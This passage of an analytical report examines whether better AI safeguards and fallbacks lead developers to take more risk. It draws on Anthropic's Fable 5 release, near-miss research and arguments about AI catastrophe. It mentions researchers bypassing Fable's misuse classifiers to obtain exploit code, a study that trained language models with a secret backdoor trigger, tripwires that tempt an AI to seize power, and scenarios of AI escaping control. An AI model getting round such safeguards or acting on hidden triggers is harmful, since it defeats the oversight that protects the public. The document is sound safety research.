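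The 5% figure is weak evidence about safety. If one session in 100,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, the classifiers could flag 5,000 sessions in every 100,000 and still miss the dangerous one. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and didn't find one. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

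Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported.

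Anthropic later made the safeguards less intrusive. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that the classifiers would step in 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and about 60% less often on cybersecurity for some users. Software developers had complained about the interruptions. The classifiers may have become better at recognising harmless questions, or they may have started letting more doubtful ones through, and the percentages fit either explanation.

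On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models. He said this was because the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

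### Which of the safeguards are fallbacks?

If the failure is someone successfully misusing the model, Anthropic's measures divide up roughly like this:

| Measure | Effect | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Training Fable to refuse dangerous requests | Fewer dangerous answers | Prevention |
| Classifiers | Stop Fable from answering requests they flag | Prevention |
| Sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 | Replaces Fable's answer with a weaker one | Both |
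| Monitoring, and keeping customers' data for 30 days | Helps staff notice and stop an attack that got through | Mostly fallback |
| Withdrawing the model | Stops any further misuse | Fallback |
| Giving defenders early access | Lets them repair flaws before attackers use them | Mostly fallback |

Anthropic describes flagged requests as "falling back" to Opus, but this limits the harm only from attempts that the classifiers catch. An attacker who gets past them receives Fable's full answer. The safeguards that made the release possible therefore worked mostly by preventing misuse rather than by making it less severe, so the case is better evidence about how a developer responds to safeguards in general than about how it responds to fallbacks.

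Fallbacks played a part in Anthropic's argument for releasing Fable. Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and relied on monitoring to detect and shut down any that worked. Without the monitoring, it would have had to improve its classifiers or tolerate more misuse.

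The June suspension also tested the most drastic fallback, withdrawing a model from all customers. Anthropic could do this on the day it decided to, but it did so only under a government order that it thought was a mistake. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, almost all new releases in the industry would stop. A developer that counts on being able to withdraw a model should also consider how bad things would have to get before it was willing to.

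### How a better safeguard becomes permission

Anthropic's approach to Fable follows the logic of the safety frameworks that the leading developers have published. The company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and relied on if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The same promise means that a company that builds the safeguards may go ahead.

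Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks that Anthropic (2026) calls "broadly similar". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. It also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. For models that have reached a critical level of capability, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a review of the argument that the model is safe enough before general release.

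A framework of this kind works rather like the thermostat in Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis. If a developer may release anything whose risk is below a fixed level, and always goes up to that level, each improvement in safeguards allows a more capable model with the same risk as the last one, so the policy itself fully offsets the safety gain. Anthropic defended Fable in this way in June, claiming that the safeguards made its risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". On that account, the public got a much more useful model with about the same risk.

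Using safeguards to release a more dangerous system can be reasonable if the permitted level of risk is low and the developer can tell when the risk has reached that level. Anthropic has found the second condition hard to meet. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be more informative, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

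This was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy on 24 February 2026. The company also cited slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements alone. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds public, nonbinding safety goals on which the company will grade itself. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

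In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth much.

Yet Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview less than three months after dropping the pledge. A comment on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the company as explaining in its safety report that the policy's requirements were not the reason. A developer can therefore show restraint without a rule requiring it, but that restraint lasts only as long as the developer thinks it is warranted, and outsiders have less basis for holding the developer to it.

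### Did the safeguards raise the risk or lower it?

Anthropic's account supports the view that safeguards raised the risk. The company withheld Mythos Preview from the public, improved its safeguards, and then released a similar model to what it described as hundreds of millions of people. This looks like the most worrying case in Trammell's model of a single developer, in which better safety leads the developer to release a system it would otherwise have withheld. Mythos Preview already carried some risk, since Glasswing partners were using it and someone might have stolen it, but general release gave far more people the chance to misuse the technology.

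Whether expected harm rose depends on what Anthropic would have done without the safeguards. Suppose releasing the model to everyone without safeguards would cause 100 units of expected harm, while keeping it within a small group would cause 1. The table shows how likely an unguarded release would have to be for the safeguards to reduce expected harm. The figures are invented, and the results are this report's calculation.

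| Harm the safeguards remove | Expected harm of a guarded release | Safeguards help if the chance of an unguarded release was above |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0% |
| 95% | 5 | 4% |
| 80% | 20 | 19% |
| 50% | 50 | 49% |

If the safeguards remove 95% of the harm, they are worth having even if there was only a 1 in 20 chance that Anthropic would have released the model unprotected. If they remove only half, defending them requires arguing that an unprotected release was about as likely as not. Better safeguards therefore both reduce the harm from a release and make it easier to show that the release was no worse than the alternative.

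Anthropic probably wouldn't have released Fable without any safeguards. It held back in April, and again in the autumn, when it thought its classifiers weren't good enough. But it might have released Fable with weaker safeguards, and a rival might have released something just as capable. If a rival would have done so within a few months, Fable's release added risk mainly during those months.

It is hard to say how close the rivals were. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, but those flaws were fairly simple, and Anthropic maintains that the bypass never exposed Fable's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's releases may also affect what its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races to build more powerful AI, it induces others to race too. If he is right, one can't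 assume that a rival's next release would have happened anyway.

Defenders of conditional release would object that asking what happened after the safeguards appeared ignores why they were built. Anthropic built them because it wanted to release the model. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The company also credits its scaling policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers. If the prospect of release led Anthropic to build the safeguards, a critic can't assume that it would have built them and then not released the model.

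Amodei wants governments to use the same incentive. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he has proposed blocking the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security improve to match. He prefers this to limiting the computing power that companies can use for AI research, because a company that has to wait for its safeguards has a reason to improve them. Such a law could also let a regulator set the acceptable level of risk, which a company with a product to sell may be tempted to set too high.

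The safeguards very probably led Anthropic to release Fable earlier. This raised the risk of misuse in the summer of 2026 compared with keeping the model restricted for longer, though nobody has measured by how much. It is much less clear that the safeguards raised the risk over several years, because Anthropic was already committed to releasing models of this class eventually and other companies were making their own. The safeguards look worst when compared with never releasing the model, but that is the least realistic of the alternatives.

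### Were developers holding back in the first place?

Trammell suggested in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback might already have led to risk compensation in the AI industry. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people prefer. This makes the model more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable and possibly more dangerous models than they otherwise would have.

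The suggestion is hard to test because the technique also makes models more useful. A company that used it and then released a riskier model might have felt safer, or might have had a better product. Fable's classifiers provide a clearer test because they don't make the model more capable and they annoy customers. It's therefore difficult to explain their effect on the release except through safety.

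The reader who replied to Trammell thought AI developers were showing no meaningful restraint that safety work could erode. In Anthropic's case, the events of 2026 are evidence against this. The company had a finished model that customers would have paid for, but it kept most of them waiting for about two months. Its autumn pause delayed other launches and has no fixed end.

The reply is more convincing as a description of AI development as a whole. Restricting a model's release doesn't stop a company from using the model to build the next one. Anthropic is only now experimenting with a 14-day delay before it does that, whereas Amodei has suggested that the law might require 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that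 AI couldn't be built safely.

It is also unclear how much the restraint costs. Amodei describes the delays as costly, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after his announcement. Investors may have thought that a six-week delay hardly mattered, or that a reputation for caution was good for business. They may also have been reacting to rumours that weekend about a code-breaking breakthrough at the company.

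There is less evidence about other developers. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, but a company can support a rule for everyone without holding back its own product. One company's behaviour over eight months is weak evidence about the whole industry.

Only a company that was holding back can respond to a better safeguard by releasing more, as Anthropic did in June. The autumn pause was the same response in reverse, since a safeguard that looked too weak led to fewer releases. This is awkward for people working on safeguards, because it would be odd to want developers to give less weight to their safeguards, even though that would make the offset smaller.

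Trammell's reader also argued that once developers do hold back, the most dangerous one is likely to be whichever sees the least risk, because it will go ahead while the others wait. Research that gives developers a similar picture of the danger could help, even if riskier behavior offsets much of the benefit of safeguards. Anthropic hoped its capability levels would create this kind of agreement, but says they mostly didn't, because it was so hard to tell when a model had passed one.

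Amodei has since come to believe that better safeguards are not enough. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that companies must also slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that prevention "has time to keep up". A slower pace would act like the maximum capability in Trammell's model, limiting how much developers could offset better safeguards by releasing more dangerous systems.

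### Have developers cut prevention because they had fallbacks?

The public accounts of the Mythos and Fable releases contain no report of a developer cutting prevention work because a fallback was available. This is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic wrote most of those accounts, and a company has little reason to announce that it cancelled some testing because its monitoring was good.

The staffing changes Anthropic has reported point the other way. It doubled its safeguards staff before Fable's launch. It also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in the months before Amodei's November essay, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These numbers include people working on fallbacks such as monitoring, so they don't show how much of the increase went to prevention.

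Anthropic didn't cite a fallback as a reason for either of two decisions that might look like cuts to its safeguards. In September, it made its classifiers less intrusive. It already had monitoring to catch attacks that got through, which may have made the change easier to accept, but the company had promised at the launch to reduce false alarms and customers were complaining about them, which is enough to explain the change. In February, it dropped its pledge to pause, blaming competition, government inaction and uncertain tests.

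Sending flagged requests to Opus may even have strengthened prevention by letting Anthropic flag more of them. If a classifier's mistake left a biologist with no answer, Anthropic would be under pressure to flag as few requests as possible. Because the biologist gets a decent answer from the weaker model instead, a mistake matters much less, and the company can flag anything doubtful. Anthropic made part of this argument when it called an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

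To find out whether fallbacks lead developers to do less prevention, researchers would need to know how many people a developer had working on each, and how long it tested its models, before and after it introduced a new fallback. They would also need a comparison, such as a similar company that didn't introduce one, because a growing company can hire more safety staff every year and still do less prevention than it would have done without the fallback.

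## What changes when a failure could happen only once?

Drivers, bankers and AI companies all get feedback on the risks they take. A company with weak safeguards, for example, usually finds out when someone misuses its model and people complain. Nearly all the evidence about offsets comes from dangers that people face repeatedly, like these. If an AI system killed everyone or took permanent control, nobody could apply the lesson. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records three speakers who argue that we can't learn to align AI by trial and error because the first error may be fatal.

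### What people learn from repeated risks

Suppose a company believes its rollback tool can undo nine errors in ten, but it can undo only five. After 20 errors, the company will have suffered about ten permanent losses instead of the roughly two it expected. It will probably then rely on the tool less, so its risk-taking will offset less of the tool's benefit.

Royal (2016), in *Dynamics in Risk Taking with a Low-Probability Hazard*, observed this kind of learning in an experiment where participants with real money at stake decided whether to insure against a rare disaster. Those who experienced more disasters were more likely to insure. With enough experience, the median participant's estimate of the risk came close to the true figure.

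Participants also took more risk when they faced the same danger repeatedly than when they faced it once, perhaps because they tended to stick with their previous choice. Each time a company releases a model, it makes a decision that could cause a catastrophe, and that decision can become routine even though the catastrophe can happen only once. The finding therefore may not mean that companies will take more care over a one-time catastrophe.

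A long run of safe releases is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Suppose each release has either a 1% or a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a company considers the two equally likely. After 50 releases without a catastrophe, by this report's calculation, the company should still give the higher figure a 39% chance of being right. Its staff, like residents behind a levee, may conclude that the risk is much lower than the evidence supports.

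### What is missing for a single catastrophe

Nobody can fully test a fallback against a catastrophe that has never happened, whereas seat belts are tested in thousands of real crashes every day. By this report's calculation, engineers would need about 300 realistic trials without a failure to be 95% sure that an emergency shutdown fails less than once in 100 uses. They can test the shutdown on weaker AI systems, but a system that could take over might also be able to disable it.

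Developers can test each layer of protection separately, but the layers may fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven conditions that might defeat many safety techniques at once. If an alignment method and a shutdown system each fail one time in ten, both will fail together one time in 100 if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if the same condition causes both.

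Without full tests of the fallback, the offset could be larger or smaller. A company that overrates its fallback will take too much extra risk, while one that distrusts it may take none. Repeated failures would eventually correct both companies, but if a catastrophe can happen only once, both can keep their initial beliefs, and the overconfident company is more likely to release something dangerous. The lack of full testing therefore probably makes the offset larger across the whole industry.

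A company also can't correct a mistaken response after an irreversible catastrophe. The taxi company in Munich, by contrast, could make its drivers pay for repairs after it had seen the accident figures. A company that understands that it can't correct a mistake later has a good reason to wait until it knows more before responding, which makes the offset smaller.

A strong fallback can remove that reason. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company releasing it would bear all the harm. If the system is safe, releasing it now is worth 10 units to the company. If the company waits a year, it will learn from research whether the system is safe, but a safe release will then be worth only 9. These figures are invented, and the results are this report's calculation.

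| Harm from a catastrophe | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting | Choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1 | 8.1 | Wait | 0 |
| 50 | 4 | 8.1 | Wait | 0 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 8.1 | Release now | 0.5 |

A fallback changes the company's decision only if it removes more than 91% of the harm, so halving the harm isn't enough. Above that threshold, the company would rather find out whether the failure will happen by trying.

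Some irreversible failures would happen gradually. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones, a distinction that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss in a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI. A decisive risk, such as a nuclear holocaust, happens all at once, while an accumulative risk, such as a financial crisis, builds up. If people slowly handed control to AI systems, they would have more chances to notice a mistake. But no single step would add much danger, so there might never be an obvious moment to shut the systems down.

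### When people escape by luck

Smaller failures could provide some of the missing feedback if people treated them as warnings. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people do this with near misses, which they define as events in which chance helped to avert a failure.

In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss got about the same ratings as the successful one, and only the manager whose mission failed got significantly different ratings. An organisation that judges its managers this way gives them little reason to examine a near miss.

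In later studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from quick associations and the estimate from deliberate reasoning. If so, an AI developer could have an accurate risk estimate and still gradually make riskier releases.

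Near misses don't always reassure people. Researchers writing on PreventionWeb divide them into "resilient" near misses, which make a system look robust, and "vulnerable" ones, which make it look fragile. If a mudslide stops at a row of trees just above a house, the owner may conclude either that the trees protect the house or that it was nearly destroyed.

In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) gave people a hurricane scenario. Participants who learned of an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those given no near-miss information. An earlier near miss with conspicuous bad consequences did not have this effect. The harmless near miss seems to have made people more optimistic without changing their general appetite for risk.

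Expertise may not do much to stop people from becoming less cautious after a near miss. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, claims that these specialists are almost the only people who routinely see near misses as warnings. But Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes research on floods and hurricanes in which both professional risk experts and the general public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

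The strongest contrary evidence comes from *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022), which combined seven experiments with 841 students. In each of 400 rounds, participants chose a house in one of three simulated villages and paid a small cost if they moved. One village was safe. Another had rare disasters that hit about 90% of its houses. The third had disasters ten times as often, but they hit only about 9% of its houses, so any one house faced the same risk in both dangerous villages.

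Participants became slightly more likely to move after a near miss, in which a disaster hit neighbouring houses but not their own. The share who moved rose by 14 percentage points in the village with rare, large disasters and by 8 points in the village with frequent, small ones, compared with 53 and 45 points after a direct hit. Even the small response to near misses may overstate people's caution, because some participants moved to another house in the same village, where the risk was no lower.

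The two sets of results may be compatible. Liang and colleagues told participants the exact odds and showed them the damaged houses next door, whereas the reassuring near misses in the hurricane study left no damage. People may be more likely to take a near miss as a warning if they can see the damage to someone else.

### Does a fallback hide the warning?

When a fallback contains a failure, it is reasonable to feel somewhat safer, because design rather than luck limited the damage. But people risk overlooking what the failure shows about the AI system.

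Suppose a company expects its AI agent to delete customers' files by mistake five times a year. The agent does so 20 times, and the restore tool recovers everything. Managers who track only losses may be pleased. But if one such deletion in 100 also destroys the backups, the chance of a permanent loss that year was 18%, compared with the 5% the company had planned for. The managers would have seen the problem if they had counted deletions.

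People seem to respond much more to losses than to information. Royal found that participants gave more weight to disasters that reduced their own earnings than to disasters that didn't. In the village experiments, a direct hit had roughly four to six times the effect of a near miss. A fallback removes much of the loss but leaves the information, which affects people less.

Smaller disasters may also be easier to tolerate. After their first disaster, 52% of the participants living in the village with rare, large disasters left it, compared with 28% in the village with frequent, small ones, although each house faced the same risk. If a fallback replaced occasional disasters with frequent small incidents, a company might keep using an AI system it would otherwise have withdrawn.

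*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that dangerous fields stay safe by preserving ways to report mistakes, challenge decisions and recover, rather than by eliminating mistakes. It recommends that safety reviews ask whether an AI system makes an institution better or worse at correcting its errors. The same question applies to a fallback. A restore tool that silently repairs every deletion makes the company worse at correcting its errors, even though its customers lose less.

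For the largest failures, a fallback could give people a warning while they can still act on it. If they survive an AI system's attempt to take control, they can find out what went wrong and perhaps stop another attempt. The fallback then does more good than just reducing the immediate harm.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose using AI accidents as warnings to win support for a ban on research into more powerful systems. On this view, making accidents rarer or less severe has a hidden downside, because it makes a ban less likely.

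Sterri and Skjelbred raise several objections in *Automation and Its Discontents*. Companies that profit from AI could describe a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a huge one might leave no time to act. An AI system might also take over without any accident beforehand. Finally, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come.

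Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want to make use of accidents that happen, and don't support causing or allowing them. That position is compatible with fallbacks, since people can contain an accident and still publicise how bad it could have been. But the near-miss research gives some reason to doubt that an accident would alarm the public if it did little harm.

### The climber and the chalk

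*A Climb to Armageddon?*, by Cappelen and colleagues, makes a different argument against safety measures, one that doesn't depend on how people interpret failures. In its example, a rock climber who is doomed to fall asks for chalk when she is only four feet up, where a fall would break a few bones. The argument is that you shouldn't give it to her, because it would help her reach a height where a fall could kill her.

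The argument about AI has four premises:

1. **Certain failure:** A serious AI failure will happen. One suggested threshold is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse:** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
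4. **Common decency:** If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

If all four premises are true, we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The second and third premises concern averages, so individual exceptions due to luck don't refute them. A fall from higher up a cliff does more damage on average, even though spikes or pillows at the bottom could change the outcome of a particular fall. The argument doesn't apply to every kind of safety. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make it more dangerous later. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, and anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to decide which premise to reject.

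The table uses invented figures to show how delay can make the first failure worse. A failure in the first year kills 10,000 people, one in the second year kills 20,000, and so on as AI becomes more powerful. Safety work lowers the chance of failure in each year and changes nothing else. The results were calculated for this report and count only deaths from the first failure.

| Yearly chance of failure | Expected deaths if the danger never ends | Chance of a failure within ten years | Expected deaths if the danger ends after ten years |
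|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 | 99.9% | 20,000 |
| 20% | 50,000 | 89% | 34,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 65% | 30,000 |
| 5% | 200,000 | 40% | 20,000 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 10% | 5,000 |

If the danger never ends, a failure will eventually happen, and better safety always raises the expected number of deaths. If the danger ends after ten years, perhaps because researchers have solved the problem or governments have halted development, improving safety can still raise expected deaths at first. But very good safety saves most of the lives, because a failure may never happen.

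### Testing the premises

The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Cappelen and colleagues reply that making failures rarer isn't enough, because that only postpones a worse one. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, which is at least possible. If the yearly chance of failure started at 10% and halved every year, the chance of a failure ever happening would be only about 19%, by this report's calculation.

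They give three reasons to expect less progress than that:

- Safety depends on fallible people and devices, such as programmers, regulators and emergency power switches, which limit how reliable it can become.
- Near-perfect safety requires very fine control, while causing damage doesn't. They compare it to darts, where hitting the innermost tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye.
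- Even if AI helps to make AI safe, its ability to do harm may sometimes get ahead. If Superman and Lex Luthor both keep growing stronger, one brief period in which Luthor is ahead is enough for a disaster.

These are good reasons to think a failure is likely, but the argument requires more than that. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that the obstacles they see to aligning AI don't prove that alignment will fail. They also accept the philosopher Leonard Dung's suggestion that well-behaved AI systems might keep dangerous ones in check.

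The second premise may fail high on the cliff, because climbing higher doesn't make a fall worse once it is certain to be fatal. If AI could already kill everyone, and nothing could be worse than that, delaying the failure would give people more years of life without making it any worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument would then apply only before AI reaches that point, but they doubt that there is a limit to how bad a failure could be, since an AI system could also torture people forever.

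Whether the third premise holds depends on the safety measure. When the paper appeared on LessWrong, one reader objected that Cappelen and colleagues had overlooked the main measure many safety advocates want, a pause or stop, which would keep the climber where she is. Another reader, who designs alignment methods, thought the paper's criticism did apply to alignment work, but noted that people seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising way to align AI. If so, alignment work, the chalk in this case, isn't what is taking the climber higher.

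The argument also leaves out every failure after the first, so it can give the wrong answer. In an example from the paper, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should obviously still save it.

Cappelen and colleagues agree about that case, but reply that an AI Armageddon isn't certain and that losing the village might lead the town to improve its security. Safety could also make the final disaster come sooner if AI that seemed safe attracted more investment.

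This reply makes the argument depend on warnings after all. Withholding the chalk helps only if the small fall persuades the climber to stop or teaches her to climb more safely. If she breaks an ankle, recovers and sets off again as before, withholding it has only added an injury. The near-miss experiments don't settle whether AI developers would learn this way, because 10,000 deaths would be far more shocking than a lucky escape.

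The fourth premise is hard to reject, but people can disagree about what counts as worse. A climber might think reaching a great height is worth a fatal fall. Similarly, AI might cure terrible diseases before it fails. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a gamble, since an AI system that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus.

### Why nobody has to become less careful

In risk compensation, the climber takes more chances because the chalk makes her feel safer. In the argument from *A Climb to Armageddon?*, she climbs as carefully as ever but gets higher because the chalk works. In the table, AI also grows at the same pace however safe it is. A developer could prevent risk compensation by keeping its plans unchanged when safety improved, but the first failure would still come later and do more damage. Risk compensation, however, can raise expected harm even when a failure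 is unlikely.

Chalk is a form of prevention because it makes a fall less likely at any given moment. A fallback is more like a net. If the climber takes no extra chances, a net softens her fall without helping her climb higher. The argument therefore has less force against fallbacks.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss nets under the heading of mitigation. Someone who relies on mitigation can accept that a failure is certain but deny that it must get worse as AI becomes more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that mitigation could prevent an Armageddon, partly because damage is much harder to undo than to cause. Mitigation also relies on fallible people, rules and devices, and even if it keeps up on average, a brief lapse could be devastating once AI is powerful enough.

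These objections show that mitigation may be too weak, which isn't a reason to remove it. The argument that mitigation does harm depends on the earlier point that it may delay failures or make them less predictable.

Cappelen and colleagues themselves weaken the second premise by accepting handles that both prevent and soften a fall, because a higher fall is then not necessarily a worse one. In the table, if the danger never ends, a safety measure that cuts the yearly chance of failure from 10% to 5% doubles expected deaths from 100,000 to 200,000. If the measure also prevents 60% of the deaths when a failure happens, expected deaths fall to 80,000, fewer than without the measure. If it prevents only 40%, they are 120,000. The measure has to prevent more than half of the deaths to be worth adopting, and it has to keep doing so as AI becomes more powerful.

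## Would making the worst AI outcomes less bad change what developers do?

A safety net gives a climber a reason to take more chances because it protects her. Some proposed AI fallbacks, which address s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), would mainly protect others rather than the developers.

### Fail-safe measures

In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argued that a good outcome from very powerful AI requires its builders to get many difficult things right, but that avoiding the very worst outcomes might be much easier. Few people were working on avoiding those outcomes, and Gloor expected people with almost any moral view to find such work at worst "unobjectionable".

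The AI in these scenarios is usually indifferent rather than cruel. For example, an AI that has escaped human control might create vast numbers of smaller programs to run its factories, and some of those programs might be able to suffer. In other scenarios, the builders give the AI the goal of filling the universe with happy creatures, but a programming mistake makes the creatures miserable.

One of Gloor's proposals is to give an AI a simple, unambitious backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. The hard part is choosing the checks and making sure the backup takes over at the right time. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Sotala and Gloor add that the backup goal shouldn't be to reduce suffering, because a rival AI could then create suffering to extort concessions.

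Another proposal is for researchers to give an experimental AI a dummy goal in early tests. The goal would be interesting enough for them to measure the AI's progress but would do relatively little harm if the AI unexpectedly became very powerful.

In *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, Tobias Baumann lists tripwires as a research idea. Developers could make it look to an AI as if it can gain power through extortion, and shut it down if it tries. Baumann concedes that a superintelligent AI might recognise the trap.

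Later work takes up the same idea. Forethought's *Project Ideas* includes "backup plans" for a world in which AI seizes power despite efforts to align it. *Plan B* (Stastny, 2025) describes an experiment on making language models fail less severely. The researchers first trained models to refuse harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, unless a secret trigger appeared. Then, without the trigger, they trained the models to prefer refusing to answering, and useless answers to useful ones. When the trigger was restored, the models gave far fewer highly harmful answers, whereas ordinary safety training had made little difference.

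The models also became slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests in general, although the extra answers were almost never useful. Failures became more common but milder, as in risk compensation, though no person took more risk. The experiment is far from preventing an s-risk, and Stastny is very uncertain which traits would make an uncontrolled AI less harmful.

Neither Gloor's paper nor *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* discusses whether developers would respond by taking more risk. Gloor warns that some of this work could speed up AI development, but doesn't say that developers might feel safer. *Focus areas* discusses whether an AI would try to remove its safety measures, but not how its developers would behave.

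Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* comes closer. Suppose a hostile AI threatens to kill people unless another AI hands over money. The second AI's designers could give it an additional goal that it cares strongly about but is otherwise meaningless, such as preventing the creation of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres wide. The hostile AI might then threaten to make the sphere instead, and nobody would die if it carried out that threat.

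Baumann wants this change to leave threats no more attractive than before. But threatening to make a sphere might be more attractive than threatening to kill someone, for instance because death threats are illegal. Milder threats could then become more frequent, and victims would lose more money. This resembles the worry about risk compensation, except that it concerns the people or AI systems making threats rather than developers.

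### A loss that someone else bears

One reason to expect little risk compensation from developers is that people respond to the part of a loss that they bear or care about. If an uncontrolled AI would kill a company's founders, preventing it from creating suffering minds afterwards barely changes what the founders themselves stand to lose. Emergency defences likewise give a company no financial reason to take more risk if the remaining damage would bankrupt it.

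Suppose a developer can choose between a cautious release with a 5% chance of failure and a bold one with a 10% chance. The bold release would bring the developer 4 extra units of benefit. A failure would do 100 units of harm to the developer and 10,000 to other people. The added risk of the bold release means 5 more units of expected harm to the developer, which is more than the extra benefit, so the developer chooses the cautious release.

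The table compares two fallbacks for a developer that cares only about itself. The figures are invented, and the results are this report's own calculation.

| Fallback | Developer's own loss | Harm to others | Cost to the developer of the added risk | Developer's choice | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10,000 | 5 | Cautious | 505 |
| Protects others | 100 | 1,000 | 5 | Cautious | 55 |
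| Protects the developer | 50 | 10,000 | 2.5 | Bold | 1,005 |

The fallback that protects others removes far more harm than the one that protects the developer, and it doesn't change the developer's choice, so expected harm falls by 89%. The fallback that protects the developer removes only 50 units from a total loss of 10,100, but it makes the bold release worthwhile for the developer, so expected harm almost doubles. In the single-developer model, the fallback that protects others would not change k, the developer's own stake in avoiding a catastrophe.

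This argument depends on who would suffer. Sotala and Gloor also discuss outcomes in which everyone endures a fate worse than death. A developer that expected to be among the victims would have much more to gain from a fallback, and might respond as the last row of the table describes. The argument is stronger when the victims would be the AI's worker programs or creatures in its simulations.

The same indifference gives a selfish developer no reason to pay for the fallback. Gloor acknowledges that it would be hard to get careless projects to adopt such measures. Projects that adopt them voluntarily are more likely to care about other people, and therefore more likely to change their behavior in response.

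### Developers who care about others

A developer that cares about others starts out more cautious, so it has some caution to lose. For example, suppose the bold release is worth an extra 10 units instead of 4. A selfish developer would already choose it, because its own loss from the added risk is only 5 units.

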